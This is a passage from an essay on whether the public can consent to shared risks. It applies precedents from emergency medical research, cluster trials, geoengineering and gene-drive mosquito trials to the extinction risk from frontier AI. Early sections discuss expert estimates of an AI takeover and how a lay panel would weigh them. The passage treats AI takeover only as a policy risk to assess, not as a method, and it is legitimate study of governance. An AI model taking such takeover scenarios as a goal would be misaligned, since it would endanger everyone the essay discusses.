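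A panel might use these layers to assess, for example, a technology journalist's case against the extinction scenario. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, Franzen (2026) argues that any AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would also be intelligent enough to value humanity's existence. The usual reply is that intelligence helps a system reach its goals but doesn't determine what they are. Franzen also argues that people would have equally powerful AIs on their side, but someone who is worried will ask how anyone could be sure of that. Panel members who know only the first layer might be persuaded by whichever side speaks first.

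Hearing all this takes time and is unpleasant. Gowers had avoided the subject partly because he feared the moral responsibilities he would face if he came to believe in the danger. He read a book about it within 24 hours, and he still describes himself as far too uncertain to persuade anyone of a particular position. Members of a panel that met for a few weekends could easily end up just as uncertain. This would not make their decision uninformed, since people who have studied the question for years are often uncertain too.

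Organisers could also break each estimate into steps. Christiano told Patel that there was perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers did not slow down. If a takeover requires superintelligence, a 10 per cent risk of takeover implies roughly a 30 per cent risk once superintelligence exists. A sceptic could then tell the panel whether she rejects the one-in-three figure, the 30 per cent figure or both. Forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute panel disagreed about another step, and some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. Ordinary people may have useful views on how governments react to warnings, but few could judge a method of training AI.

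### How people react to uncertainty

Officials sometimes hide uncertainty because they fear that admitting it will reduce the public's trust. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested whether it does in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), using five experiments with 5,780 people in total. Participants read about matters such as unemployment or the number of tigers in India. Some saw only a single figure, some also saw a numerical range, and others read in words that the true figure could be somewhat higher or lower. One experiment used a live article on the BBC News website. People noticed the uncertainty, but a numerical range reduced their trust in the figure and its source only slightly, if at all, while the vaguer verbal statements reduced it more.

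False confidence can also do harm. In a 2022 experiment by Eleonore Batteux and colleagues, 328 British adults read an announcement about Covid-19 vaccines that either expressed certainty or acknowledged what scientists did not know, and then read information that contradicted it. Support for the vaccines fell further among people who had read the confident version. A panel told that a system was safe would probably react similarly when the next witness disagreed.

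These results mostly concern uncertainty that experts agree about. In a 2020 review of dozens of experiments, Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice found that reporting error ranges and probabilities either improved people's responses to science or had no effect, while disagreement among experts tended to worsen them.

Insurers also treat an agreed range of probabilities differently from conflicting estimates. Laure Cabantous and colleagues (2011) asked American insurers to set premiums for hypothetical houses. In some cases, groups of experts agreed on a range of probabilities, and in others each group gave a precise figure but the figures conflicted. The insurers charged more in both cases than when the probability was well established. They tended to charge more for the conflict than for the agreed range when the risk was flood or hurricane, but less when it was fire.

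People also explain disagreement in different ways. Nathan Dieckmann and colleagues (2017) asked Americans why experts might disagree about 56 forecasts from seven fields. People with less education were more likely to think that some experts were incompetent. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable tended to suspect financial or ideological bias, while the most educated tended to blame the complexity and randomness of the world. Members of a panel could therefore hear the same two witnesses and disagree about whether to trust either. The witnesses would help by explaining why they disagree.

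Organisers should avoid relying on words like "unlikely". David Budescu and colleagues (2014) tested the standard probability phrases used in United Nations climate reports on people in 24 countries. Readers generally thought the phrases meant probabilities closer to 50 per cent than the scientists intended, and interpreted them more accurately when the numbers appeared beside the words.

None of these experiments involved a panel or a risk of extinction. Most participants read a short text alone and answered at once, whereas panel members can question the witnesses and return to a point the next day. Trust is also the wrong thing to maximise if the aim is informed consent, since someone may trust a source less because she has understood how limited its evidence is.

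### Agreeing to an unknown risk

Informed consent to the risk may seem impossible if experts cannot say whether its probability is 0.1 or 20 per cent. This objection is narrower than Yampolskiy's claim that consent to advanced AI is impossible in principle, because better evidence could resolve the disagreement.

The same argument has come up over engineered nanomaterials, tiny particles and structures that manufacturers already put in products such as sports equipment and shoe polish. Toxicologists disagree about how hazardous they are. Some philosophers want people to be able to consent to the risks, and opponents reply that consent without solid knowledge is not informed. Spruit and colleagues answer that ordinary patients also consent under uncertainty, as the volunteers for new drugs mentioned earlier do, because many drugs turn out to have unexpected side effects after they reach the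 market. On this view, consent requires an open discussion of the possible harms and of how little anyone knows about them.

It seems possible for a panel member to agree to a risk after hearing that informed people put it anywhere from below 0.1 per cent to about 50 per cent and that nobody knows how to settle the disagreement. She would be agreeing to something different if the organisers told her that the risk was 10 per cent, as though someone had measured it. According to Axios, a 10 per cent estimate inside an AI laboratory can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, but outsiders may interpret it like an aircraft maker's estimate of the chance of a crash.

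The comparison with patients has limits. Researchers usually test a drug on animals and then give small doses to a few volunteers, so they have some evidence about the worst that is likely to happen. Patients also have an illness that gives them a reason to take the risk, while Spruit and colleagues concede that the benefits of nanomaterials are less evident. More importantly, Spruit and colleagues accept Hansson's view that informed consent does not suit risks people bear collectively, and they apply their argument only to consumers and workers, who might be able to refuse individually. They answer one objection to consent under uncertainty, but they do not show how eight billion people could consent to a risk that none of them can avoid alone.

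### Who picks the experts

A panel that heard from two sceptics and two worried experts like those described above would get an average estimate of about 10 per cent. With three worried experts and one sceptic the average would be 15 per cent, and with one worried expert and three sceptics it would be 5 per cent. Whoever chooses the witnesses could therefore decide whether the risk appears to be above or below the panel's limit.

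Employees of AI companies are obvious candidates because they know the systems best, and the panel would depend on them for facts no outsider has, such as unpublished test results. But building AI is a different skill from predicting its effects. Ball complains that news coverage of Coxon and Hubinger assumed the people making the technology must know best, and cites the linguist Emily Bender's criticism of "how expertise is being constructed". Employees may also have money at stake. Axios reported that Anthropic was weeks from a share sale that could value it at $2 trillion, and that some people dismissed Hubinger's warning as marketing, though an employee with shares might just as easily have a reason to play down the danger.

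Inviting one witness from each side can mislead people about how much experts agree. In experiments published in 2016, the psychologist Derek Koehler told participants exactly how many experts were on each side of various questions. Some participants also read comments from one expert on each side, and they were worse at distinguishing issues on which the experts largely agreed from issues on which they were divided.

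One solution is to use a survey with a published method to show the panel how common each view is, and separately let each camp choose the people best able to argue for its view. The survey would need to include forecasters and specialists in fields such as biology and security, as well as AI researchers, and report each group separately. Panel members could then call further witnesses, including people like Ball who reject the question. The organisers should not count a witness who refuses to estimate the risk as a zero in the average, because she has not said that the risk is zero.

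## Research rules for people who cannot each be asked

Someone who arrives at a hospital unconscious and bleeding can't weigh conflicting expert estimates, but doctors can only learn which emergency treatments work by testing them on such patients. Medicine therefore has rules for exposing people to risk without their consent. A defender of frontier AI could cite these rules as precedents, because they come from the field that takes consent most seriously.

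### Emergency research

In 1996 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) created an exception to informed consent for emergency research. The current rule, eCFR's *Exception from informed consent requirements for emergency research*, lets an institutional review board, a committee that vets research on human subjects, approve a trial under the exception if a doctor with no other part in the trial agrees and several conditions are met. The patients' lives must be in danger, and the available treatments must be unproven or unsatisfactory. The patients must be unable to consent because of their condition, there must be too little time to get consent from a legal representative before treatment has to start, and researchers must have no reasonable way to identify likely patients in advance. Animal and other earlier studies must support the prospect of a direct benefit to each patient, and the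 risks must be reasonable given the patient's condition. The trial must also be impracticable without the exception.

Even then, while there is still time for the treatment to work, researchers must keep trying to ask a legal representative for consent or, failing that, to give a relative the chance to object. Patients who recover can leave the trial at any time without penalty.

Before the trial, researchers must consult representatives of the communities where it will take place and publicise its risks and expected benefits. This consultation is not consent. The review board still decides, and the rule does not require a vote or any particular level of support, so people who object cannot stop the trial. For a recent trial of sedatives, researchers surveyed 789 patients and relatives in hospital waiting rooms. *Community Consultation and Public Disclosure for the Randomized Trial of Sedative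 Choice* reports that 92 per cent agreed with, or were indifferent to, running the trial without prior consent.

When the FDA proposed the rule, some critics objected that people who opposed such research had no way to avoid it. The FDA's *Protection of Human Subjects; Informed Consent* (1996) pointed to suggestions such as medical bracelets that record a refusal. It also stated that the agency would not consider a rule that waived consent where people would refuse if asked. The Indian Health Service had warned that some poor and minority communities distrust research, so a waiver there would enrol more people against their will.

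The best-known early trial under the rule tested PolyHeme, a blood substitute made by Northfield Laboratories. Ambulances in the trial carried no blood, so their crews gave badly bleeding patients either salt water or PolyHeme, chosen at random. In hospital, the salt water group received blood as needed, while the PolyHeme group continued to receive PolyHeme, up to six units over as long as 12 hours. Hospital staff tried to get consent, but patients stayed in the trial unless someone refused.

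The ethicists Ken Kipnis, Nancy King and Robert Nelson objected to the trial in an open letter to review boards. Grassley (2006), then chairman of the Senate Finance Committee, forwarded the letter to the FDA. The ethicists accepted the ambulance stage because crews had no satisfactory treatment to offer. But hospitals had blood, so they argued that the exception no longer applied once a patient arrived. They also suspected that the 12 hours imitated battlefield conditions, in which case the additional risk would benefit soldiers overseas and not the patients or their neighbours. Northfield's chief executive disagreed. Some review boards had already rejected the trial for the same reason the ethicists gave, but boards in 18 states had approved it.

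Moore, Moore and colleagues, in *Human Polymerized Hemoglobin for the Treatment of Hemorrhagic Shock*, reported results for 714 patients. Within 30 days, 13.4 per cent of those assigned to PolyHeme had died, compared with 9.6 per cent of the others, a difference that could have been due to chance. They concluded that PolyHeme's benefits outweighed its risks where blood is needed but unavailable. However, half the patients had reached hospital within 26 minutes, so conditions in the trial were little like those where blood is unavailable. PolyHeme never won approval. The ethicists thought a comparison with blood was worth making, but only with patients who consented, so even a clear success would not have answered their objection.

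### Villages, schools and hospital wards

Researchers can test some measures only on whole groups. To find out whether an advertising campaign helps people stop smoking, they might run it in some towns and not others. Residents of the towns with the campaign could hardly avoid the advertisements. In a cluster randomised trial, researchers randomly assign whole groups, such as villages, schools or hospital wards, to a treatment. The *Ottawa Statement on the Ethical Design and Conduct of Cluster Randomized Trials* (Weijer, Grimshaw and colleagues, 2012) provides the main ethical guidance for these trials.

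Researchers running these trials have often relied on gatekeepers, people or bodies that speak for a group. Under the Ottawa Statement, a school principal may permit researchers to enrol the school if the job carries the authority to make that decision and people at the school recognise it, but may not consent on behalf of individual teachers or pupils. Weijer and colleagues explain that a proxy should know the person's values well and normally decides only for someone who can't decide for herself, but gatekeepers meet neither condition.

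A lay panel on frontier AI would not be a surrogate for the public, because its members would never have met most of the people they spoke for, and most of those people can decide for themselves. The panel might be able to give permission for the group, as a school principal does for a school, if a law created it and people accepted its authority. But a gatekeeper's permission doesn't replace individual consent where the rules require that consent.

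An ethics committee may waive individual consent in a cluster trial if the researchers show that the trial would otherwise be infeasible and that it carries no more than minimal risk. Minimal risk means the risks of daily life, such as those of a routine medical examination. This limit still applies when a group is too large for researchers to ask everyone. Researchers may put up posters or hold public meetings, but neither counts as consent, and they may reject what people tell them if they have good reasons.

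Practice seems looser than the guidance. Goldstein, Shaw and colleagues (2026) reviewed trials in which groups start a treatment at different times. Of the trials that reported whether patients had consented, almost half had waived consent or not obtained it, and many gave no clear reason.

### Deciding for a patient who can't

When a patient loses the ability to decide, a relative or someone the patient chose earlier usually decides for her. Under the substituted judgment standard, this proxy tries to make the choice the patient would have made. If nobody knows enough about her wishes, the proxy can instead follow the best interests standard and choose what would be best for her.

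Proxies are often wrong about what patients want. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, drew on 16 studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and proxies. Researchers asked patients what treatment they would want in imaginary situations, mostly life-threatening ones, and asked the proxies to predict their answers. The proxies predicted correctly about 68 per cent of the time. Proxies whom the patients had chosen themselves did no better than next of kin, and discussing the patients' wishes beforehand did not help.

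Even these figures can overstate how well proxies know patients' wishes, because some questions are easy to guess. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, a study of 200 patient-proxy pairs, tested whether proxies could predict if the patient would want to join a particular trial after a stroke instead of receiving the standard drug. The proxies were right 74 per cent of the time, but guessing "no" for every patient would have been right 78.5 per cent of the time. The proxies identified only nine of the 43 patients who would have joined the trial.

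Shalowitz and colleagues tested a similarly crude method. They used surveys of Americans in general to predict that a patient would want life-saving treatment if it offered at least a 1 per cent chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and would otherwise refuse it. Their predictions were right in 78.5 per cent of cases, and proxies were right in 78.4 per cent of the same cases.

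This could encourage a supporter of lay panels, since a panel's majority is also a prediction about strangers based on what most people want, and it might be as accurate as a husband's guess about his wife. But doctors ask the husband because his wife can't answer and the law or her own earlier choice gives him the job, not because he predicts well.

### Experiments on the climate

The closest attempt to extend research ethics to a risk everyone shares concerns solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. A small test might release a few tons of particles from an aeroplane. But to distinguish the particles' effect from ordinary changes in the weather, scientists might have to alter the climate of a region or the whole world, which could disrupt rainfall and harm millions of people.

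David Morrow, Robert Kopp and Michael Oppenheimer proposed three principles for large climate experiments, adapted from medical research. Scientists should obtain the global public's consent in some appropriate form. They should protect people's basic rights, keep risks low relative to benefits and try to distribute both fairly. No experiment should last longer, cover a larger area or affect the climate more than necessary to test its hypothesis.

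The first principle is hard to apply to such an experiment because nobody can take part unless everybody does. Morrow, Kopp and Oppenheimer conclude in *Political Legitimacy in Decisions about Experiments in Solar Radiation Management* that the experiments would be impossible if each person had to consent. They argue that legitimacy does for collective decisions what consent does for individual ones. An international body with the right to decide could therefore approve an experiment even if some people objected.

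Morrow and colleagues take their test of legitimacy from the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane. The body would need the continuing consent of democratic states, and Morrow and colleagues would add at least the larger undemocratic ones. It would also have to avoid serious injustice, keep to its stated mission and do more good than any feasible alternative. The public would need ways to monitor, challenge and penalise it. A panel of benevolent experts would lack legitimacy if the public could not hold it to account, even if every member of the United Nations had voted to set it up.

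A lay panel would fail this test unless states had agreed to it and the public could challenge its decisions. Morrow and colleagues think that even a legitimate institution can make illegitimate decisions, so passing the test would not be enough. For example, a government that follows every procedure still has no right to strip an ethnic minority of its basic rights. Someone who regards a 10 per cent chance of death as a violation of basic rights could accept the panel's general authority and still deny that it may approve such a risk.

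### Checking AI against the conditions

The conditions overlap, though they differ in how much risk they allow.

| | Why nobody asks each person first | Limit on risk | Who decides | How a person can get out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency research | Patients can't answer and time is short | Reasonable for a patient in danger who may benefit directly | Review board | The patient or a representative can end participation |
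| Cluster trials with a waiver | Asking everyone is not feasible | No more than the risks of daily life | Ethics committee | Sometimes impossible |
| Medical proxies | The patient can't decide | Whatever fits her wishes or interests | Proxy | She decides again if she recovers |
| Climate experiments (proposed) | Everyone takes part or no one does | Low relative to benefits, with basic rights protected | Legitimate international body | Impossible for individuals |

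An AI company could not meet the limit on risk for cluster trials, because it would have to prove to a committee that the risk of extinction from AI is minimal. It could hardly do so while the head of one of its own safety teams put that risk above 10 per cent, as Hubinger has at Anthropic.

The emergency rule allows much greater risks, so it would be a better precedent for the company. It requires that patients' lives be in danger, and Bostrom's comparison of everyone alive with heart patients seems to fit that requirement. But a heart patient can usually talk, and researchers must ask her before enrolling her in a trial, however ill she is. Most people exposed to frontier AI can also answer, and a company that takes months to build a system has time to ask many of them.

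Their answers might also count against the company. The FDA ruled out waivers where people would refuse, and most Americans in the Future of Life Institute's poll wanted superintelligence to wait until scientists agree that it is safe. The institute campaigns on this issue, and the poll did not ask about any particular system, but the result makes it hard to assume that people would agree.

The emergency rule also applies only when there is no satisfactory treatment. If slower development could bring most of AI's benefits more safely, a company that hurried would be like a hospital that withheld blood to test PolyHeme. Bostrom could answer that waiting is not a satisfactory treatment for people who will die in the meantime, but the rule would still not cover a healthy twenty-year-old, who is not in an emergency.

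Independent review is the easiest condition to imagine for AI, but an AI board would need a much wider reach than a hospital's. A hospital board that rejected the PolyHeme trial kept it out of its own emergency department. If Belgium rejected a frontier system and another country approved it, Belgians would still face the same danger of extinction as everyone else. A company could keep applying to different countries until one agreed. The FDA anticipated part of this problem by requiring sponsors to report a board's refusal to the agency and to other boards considering the same trial.

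People could wear a bracelet to refuse PolyHeme, a blood substitute tested on trauma patients without their consent, but nobody can opt out of an extinction risk from AI. Emergency trials also have an independent monitoring committee, which can recommend stopping if too many patients die. A committee monitoring AI for an extinction-level risk would have to act on warning signs alone.

### Whether these rules apply to AI at all

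A defender of the companies can object that these rules were not written for AI developers. Weijer and colleagues define research as a systematic investigation designed to produce generalizable knowledge. People are its participants if researchers treat them, directly alter their surroundings as part of the study, or collect certain data about them. A company training a model in a data centre does none of these things to a farmer in Chad. Even within health research, *Revising ethical guidance for the evaluation of programmes and interventions* argues that the Ottawa Statement fits poorly when researchers only evaluate a programme someone else has decided to introduce.

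This is a good answer to anyone who claims that AI companies are breaking the rules of research. It also means that the companies can't cite those rules as precedents for imposing risks without consent. The FDA's exception lets doctors treat an unconscious patient because of her particular predicament and because the review board, her relatives and the monitoring committee all give her some protection. A company without any of these safeguards can't justify its actions by pointing to the exception.

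The reasons behind the rules may still apply to AI companies. Weijer and colleagues want outside committees to review research partly because researchers may have vested interests, and these companies have far more money at stake than most researchers. Climate scientists who spray particles into the upper atmosphere don't have patients either, but Legal Planet's *An Ethical Framework for Climate Intervention Research* (2024) supports independent ethical review of their proposals and suggests that universities treat it as a precedent for other high-risk technology research.

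For geoengineering, at least, approval would be harder to get for full use than for an experiment, so a company may not help its case by saying that it is launching a product. Morrow and colleagues limit their proposal to experiments and do not claim that the same international body could approve full use of the technology, which would have more serious and longer-lasting consequences. They think that decision might need stricter conditions, such as a larger role for the UN General Assembly or for bodies that represent people more directly.

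## How communities agreed to or refused gene drives and engineered mosquitoes

Over the past fifteen years, several teams of biologists have asked whole communities for permission to release altered insects or animals that no resident could avoid. Their records show whom they asked, what people answered and whether a refusal made any difference. No comparable record exists of seeking the world's permission for the large climate experiments that Morrow and colleagues had in mind, because nobody has yet carried one out.

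### How a gene drive spreads

A mosquito that carries an engineered gene on one of a pair of chromosomes passes it to about half its offspring, so a gene that neither helps nor harms its carriers stays roughly as common as it was. A gene drive makes inheritance more likely. In the usual design, the inserted DNA includes the instructions for CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen point. In the cells that make eggs or sperm, CRISPR cuts the matching chromosome, and the cell repairs the cut by copying the insertion across. Both chromosomes now carry the insertion, so nearly all the offspring inherit it, and the copying happens again in them.

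Suppose one mosquito in 1,000 carries a drive that always copies itself and does its carriers no harm, and that mosquitoes mate at random. An offspring lacks the drive only if both its parents do, so after n generations the share without it is 0.999 to the power 2ⁿ. After ten generations 64 per cent of mosquitoes carry the drive, and after twelve 98 per cent do. An ordinary gene would still be in about one mosquito in 1,000. Real drives spread less well, because the copying sometimes fails and some insects become resistant. But a drive can spread even if it harms its carriers, for example by making females infertile. Target Malaria, a non-profit research consortium, hopes to use such a drive to shrink populations of malaria-spreading mosquitoes in Africa.

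A village could agree to such a release, but it couldn't stop the mosquitoes from spreading elsewhere. *Mice Against Ticks* (Buchthal, Evans and colleagues, 2019) reports that mathematical models predict a self-propagating drive will reach most populations that interbreed with the one released, and people also accidentally carry animals around the world. In the mid-twentieth century, a naturally occurring piece of DNA called the P element, which also favours its own inheritance, spread to every wild population of a common fruit fly on six continents.

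Many engineered mosquitoes have no gene drive and are meant to die out. The British company Oxitec breeds males with a gene that kills their daughters young. Their sons survive with one copy of the gene and pass it to half of their offspring, and the daughters who inherit it die too. If each male fathers one surviving son on average, the number of carriers halves every generation, and after ten generations fewer than one in 1,000 of the original number are left.

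None of the projects described below has released an engineered gene drive. People were deciding whether to accept animals whose altered traits would fade or stay roughly where scientists released them, which is a much smaller request than accepting a gene drive.

### Two ballots in the Florida Keys

After dengue fever broke out in Key West in 2009, Oxitec and the local mosquito control district began discussing a trial of engineered mosquitoes. The Key West City Commission objected in 2012, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Oxitec planned to release three million male mosquitoes in Key Haven, a community of about 1,000 people a mile east of the city. The FDA approved the trial in August 2016. Many residents opposed it, so the district put it to voters in two ballots that November, according to the O'Neill Institute.

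*Key Haven residents vote against mosquito test*, by Roen, reports that Key Haven rejected a trial of engineered mosquitoes by 419 votes to 224 (65 per cent to 35). Monroe County, which covers the Keys, approved it by 23,218 to 16,912 (58 per cent to 42). The Cayman Compass reported that Key Haven voted on holding the trial there, while the county voted on holding it somewhere in the county, so a person could sensibly support a trial in the county and oppose one in Key Haven.

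Neither vote was binding, because the decision belonged to the district's five elected commissioners. WLRN (2016) reported that voters were filling three of those seats on the same day. They re-elected one incumbent and voted out another after 20 years. Most of the board had said they would respect the result, and the board then approved a contract with Oxitec by three votes to two, according to Gov1's *Florida Voters Move GMO Mosquitoes Trial, Zika Solve Forward*. The contract allowed the trial elsewhere in the Keys.

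That trial never took place in its original form. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) took over the review from the FDA, and Klingener (2018) reported that Oxitec had submitted a new application covering the entire Keys, with the exact site still to be decided. The company later switched to a newer type of mosquito. The Florida Keys Mosquito Control District's *Oxitec Mosquito Trial* lists the approvals that followed in 2020: the EPA's on 1 May, the state of Florida's on 16 June and the district board's, by four votes to one, on 18 August.

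Residents did not get a second ballot. Friends of the Earth, which campaigned against the project, complains in *GMO mosquitoes approved for release in Florida Keys* that the board turned down a proposal for one that November, although it had received more than 2,000 comments from Floridians opposing the release. The complaint has some merit, because the only vote residents ever had was four years old and concerned a different mosquito.

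Boxes of Oxitec's mosquito eggs were set out in the last week of April 2021. They stood on private property with the owner's permission, according to the FKMCD-Oxitec Mosquito Project's *Fact Sheet* (2021), and the project was still using volunteers' land on Vaca Key two years later (FKMCD-Oxitec Mosquito Project, 2023). Owners could refuse a box, but they could not stop Oxitec's males from flying over from a neighbor's property, although males don't bite.

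Key Haven's refusal kept the trial out of Key Haven only because the commissioners chose to respect it. The trial went ahead elsewhere in the Keys despite objections, but the releases later ended. Oxitec (2024) announced that it would release no mosquitoes that year and that monitoring up to the spring showed its mosquitoes had disappeared. Leal, the district's director, also reports in *Arboviral Disease Prevention & Management in the Florida Keys* that no engineered genes were found a few months after releases ended. The EPA now has to decide whether Oxitec may sell the mosquitoes in the United States.

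### What Target Malaria asked in Burkina Faso

Target Malaria is developing a gene drive in stages, beginning with sterile male mosquitoes, which cannot pass on their genes. *Small-scale release of non-gene drive mosquitoes in Burkina Faso* (Pare Toe, Barry and colleagues, 2021) describes how the project sought permission to release them in Bana, a village of about 130 family compounds. The researchers, who had worked there for years, interviewed 35 people and held fifteen group discussions to learn how the village made decisions and whom it trusted to make them. Villagers relied on a person's spoken word, but the scientists needed a written record, so the two sides discussed even the form of the agreement at length.

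Together they drew up a list of people who could speak for Bana. The team checked it with women, young people and ethnic minorities, then put it to a meeting of the whole village. In 2018 the chief, a councillor and two members of the village development council signed an acceptance form as representatives. They were gatekeepers like those in cluster trials, but the team had checked unusually carefully whether the village recognised them.

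To count mosquitoes, researchers asked households for permission to spray insecticide inside their homes and collect the insects that fell. A household could refuse the spraying but not the release. Pare Toe and colleagues report that nobody in Bana raised the question of individual freedom over the release, and that the group's decision seemed to take precedence over individual ones. Most villagers may well have seen it that way, but a villager who disagreed with the chief and didn't want to say so would probably have given the same impression.

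Early in 2019, the team surveyed the village again to check that people still understood and agreed. Of the 148 people who answered, 143 supported the research and 138 said the mosquitoes were not dangerous. But only 76 of 126 could describe what the release involved (60 per cent, though the article says 56). The others knew that the mosquitoes were genetically modified. By the standard doctors apply to patients, some of these people had agreed to something they did not fully understand, though few towns that have voted on fluoridation would show a better understanding of what they voted on.

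On 1 July 2019, the team released about 6,400 sterile male mosquitoes and about 8,500 unmodified ones to learn how long they lived and how far they flew. The project had told villagers to expect no reduction in malaria.

The next stage used fertile males that produce almost only sons, again without a gene drive. According to Target Malaria, in July 2025 the national biosafety and environmental agencies gave permission, a health ethics committee approved, and the villages concerned agreed. On 11 August the team released about 16,000 of these males in another village, Souroukoudingan. A week later police raided the research institute, sealed its laboratories, and searched staff and their cars for mosquitoes, according to minutes of a meeting between the scientists and their minister cited in *After ‘humiliating’ raid, Burkina Faso halts ‘gene drive’ project to fight malaria* (Kupferschmidt,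 2025). On 22 August the government announced that it had ended all the project's activities in the country. The scientists killed their remaining mosquitoes, and officials sprayed Souroukoudingan with insecticide.

APA News reported that a Burkinabè coalition that monitors biotechnology had strongly criticised the release. Whatever the government's reasons, the villagers' agreement did not stop the state from withdrawing its permission less than six weeks after granting it. A village can refuse to host a release, but its agreement is only one of the permissions a project needs.

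No restart appears to have been announced by late 2026, but other groups are continuing work elsewhere in Africa. allAfrica's *Tanzanian Researchers Adopt Gene Drive Technology As a Promising Tool Against Malaria* (2026) describes a project at Tanzania's Ifakara Health Institute to alter mosquitoes so they cannot transmit malaria. If such a drive worked, it could eventually spread to countries that had refused it, possibly including Burkina Faso.

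### Three kinds of permission in Yogyakarta

The Indonesian city of Yogyakarta accepted mosquitoes that were meant to stay, though they were not genetically modified. They carried *Wolbachia*, a common insect bacterium that makes them worse at transmitting dengue. An uninfected female's eggs don't hatch if she mates with an infected male, but an infected female's eggs hatch whichever male she mates with, and her offspring inherit the bacterium. Once *Wolbachia* is common enough in a neighbourhood, it therefore spreads through the local mosquitoes by itself, somewhat as a gene drive would. If only a few infected mosquitoes stray into a new area, the bacterium usually dies out there.

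Adi Utarini and colleagues reported the main trial in *Efficacy of Wolbachia-Infected Mosquito Deployments for the Control of Dengue* (2021). They divided part of the city into 24 areas and released the mosquitoes in 12, chosen at random. The mosquitoes cut dengue by 77 per cent. Community leaders approved the releases after a public information campaign, and householders decided whether to allow a container of eggs or a mosquito trap on their property. Patients who came to clinics with a fever gave written consent before researchers tested their blood and used the results.

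Patients could refuse to let the study use their blood, and householders could refuse to have mosquito eggs in their yards, but they depended on their leaders to keep *Wolbachia* out of the neighbourhood. The study's good result probably left fewer people wanting to dispute the leaders' right to decide for everyone, but it doesn't show that the leaders had that right.

### The islands that can stop a project

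The strongest promise to respect a refusal comes from Kevin Esvelt, an MIT biologist who in 2013 was the first to propose building gene drives with CRISPR. His project, Mice Against Ticks, aims to reduce Lyme disease on Nantucket and Martha's Vineyard, two islands off Massachusetts. Ticks mostly pick up the disease from white-footed mice. The team wants to engineer mice that carry and pass on genes for protective antibodies, then release enough of them to change the island populations for decades.

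Buchthal and colleagues consulted residents of Nantucket and Martha's Vineyard before starting any experiments. In the summer of 2016 they presented several options to about 30 people at a Nantucket Board of Health meeting and about 100 at a Martha's Vineyard library, and asked for a show of hands on some of them. People wanted mice that resisted both ticks and Lyme disease. In conversations afterwards, a smaller majority seemed to prefer using only DNA from white-footed mice, which ruled out a CRISPR-based drive. The team say they would never have built a self-propagating drive because it would probably have spread to the mainland.

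These meetings changed the design, which none of the Florida votes could do. They also partly address Asveld's objection that people usually get to judge a technology only once it is finished. But the views of 130 people who chose to come to a meeting are a poor guide to what the residents of two islands want. The Boards of Health have since appointed steering committees, each including what *Driving towards ecotechnologies* calls "a vocal skeptic". On Nantucket, the decision would go to Town Meeting, where the island's voters decide local matters in person. Malcolm MacNab, the chairman of the Board of Health, says in MIT Media Lab's *Voters to decide on intro of altered mice to combat Lyme* that it would be unfair for the board to decide and that the project could not succeed without the island's acceptance.

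In 2017, Esvelt told WBUR that the team was "committed to walking away if the community ever says no" (*One Step Closer To Making Mice That Fight Lyme, Scientists Ask Nantucket*). Walking away could waste years of work, but Esvelt thought the world might benefit from seeing researchers do it. He repeated the promise in 2025 (CBS News, *Scientists focus on genetically engineering mice to cut Lyme disease transmission*).

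Nobody has yet had to keep this promise. In October 2024 the team told Nantucket's Select Board that they had bred the first laboratory mice with inherited immunity to Lyme disease (Graziadei, 2024, *Proposal For Genetically Engineered Mice To Fight Lyme Disease On Nantucket*). They want to test the mice on a small private island before any release on Nantucket, and that test requires federal approval. The project was still at the research stage in June 2026 (McGreal, 2026, *Popular summer destination ravaged by Lyme disease bets on radical new solution*). There has been no vote on a release, so it is too early to count Nantucket as an example of either consent or refusal.

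Even a vote would leave some people out. Visitors and summer residents increase the islands' population about tenfold, and they can catch Lyme disease too, but only permanent residents vote. Martha's Vineyard has six towns, and mice released in five of them would spread to the sixth. Later residents would also live with the result. According to CBS News, Nantucket's tick problem dates to 1926, when locals voted to import two female deer as company for a lone buck. The deer and the ticks multiplied, and almost no one who has Lyme disease there today could have taken part in that vote.

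Buchthal and colleagues treat the decision as a matter of "civic governance rather than informed consent", like building a road or adding iodine to salt, because residents cannot opt out of a changed environment. They do not claim that a vote would amount to everyone's consent. This view seems right, but it means that the community decision Esvelt describes may leave people who vote no living among the mice anyway.

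### What the international rules require

In November 2018 the members of the Convention on Biological Diversity, a treaty that nearly every country except the United States has joined, met in Egypt and agreed on conditions for releasing gene drives, rather than the moratorium that campaigners had wanted. They called on governments to consider a release only after a scientific assessment of its risks, and with measures in place to limit them. Free, prior and informed consent, or a similar form of approval, must also have been "sought or obtained", where appropriate, from the indigenous peoples and local communities that the release might affect.

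Free, prior and informed consent comes from the law on indigenous rights. People must be free from pressure, know the facts and decide before the project starts. They generally decide together through their own institutions, so this is community authorisation and doesn't require each member to agree. Under the 2018 wording, a government could argue that it had sought consent even if the community refused, and the consent requirement applies only "in accordance with national circumstances and legislation".

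Taken strictly, the condition would be extremely hard to meet for a drive that spreads, because a malaria drive could affect most communities in tropical Africa. If each community had a veto, any one of them could block the release, which would produce Hansson's society of stalemates with villages in place of individuals. Without vetoes, mosquitoes could spread from the next district into a village that had refused them. The members of the convention left this problem to national governments.

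The second edition of the World Health Organization's *Guidance framework for testing of genetically modified mosquitoes* (2021) separates individual consent from community authorisation. Researchers need informed consent from research subjects, such as people who give blood or personal information. Living where the mosquitoes fly does not by itself make someone a research subject. For the release, researchers should engage with the community and seek its agreement through a process that people there accept.

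Bana and Yogyakarta both roughly followed this division, which is a sensible way to run a trial because it reserves individual consent for things a person can refuse. The drawback is that objectors are usually worried about the release, and each person has only a share in that collective decision, although they have an individual right to refuse a blood test.

### Who counts as the community

The Florida ballots show that the result can depend on where the organisers draw the boundary. On the same day, voters in Key Haven rejected much the same mosquitoes that voters in the county accepted. A sponsor who decides which area votes can therefore often determine the result. Key Haven had the better claim to decide about Key Haven, since its residents would have had most of the mosquitoes. But a successful trial would have helped protect the whole county from dengue and Zika, so the rest of the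 county had a stake as well.

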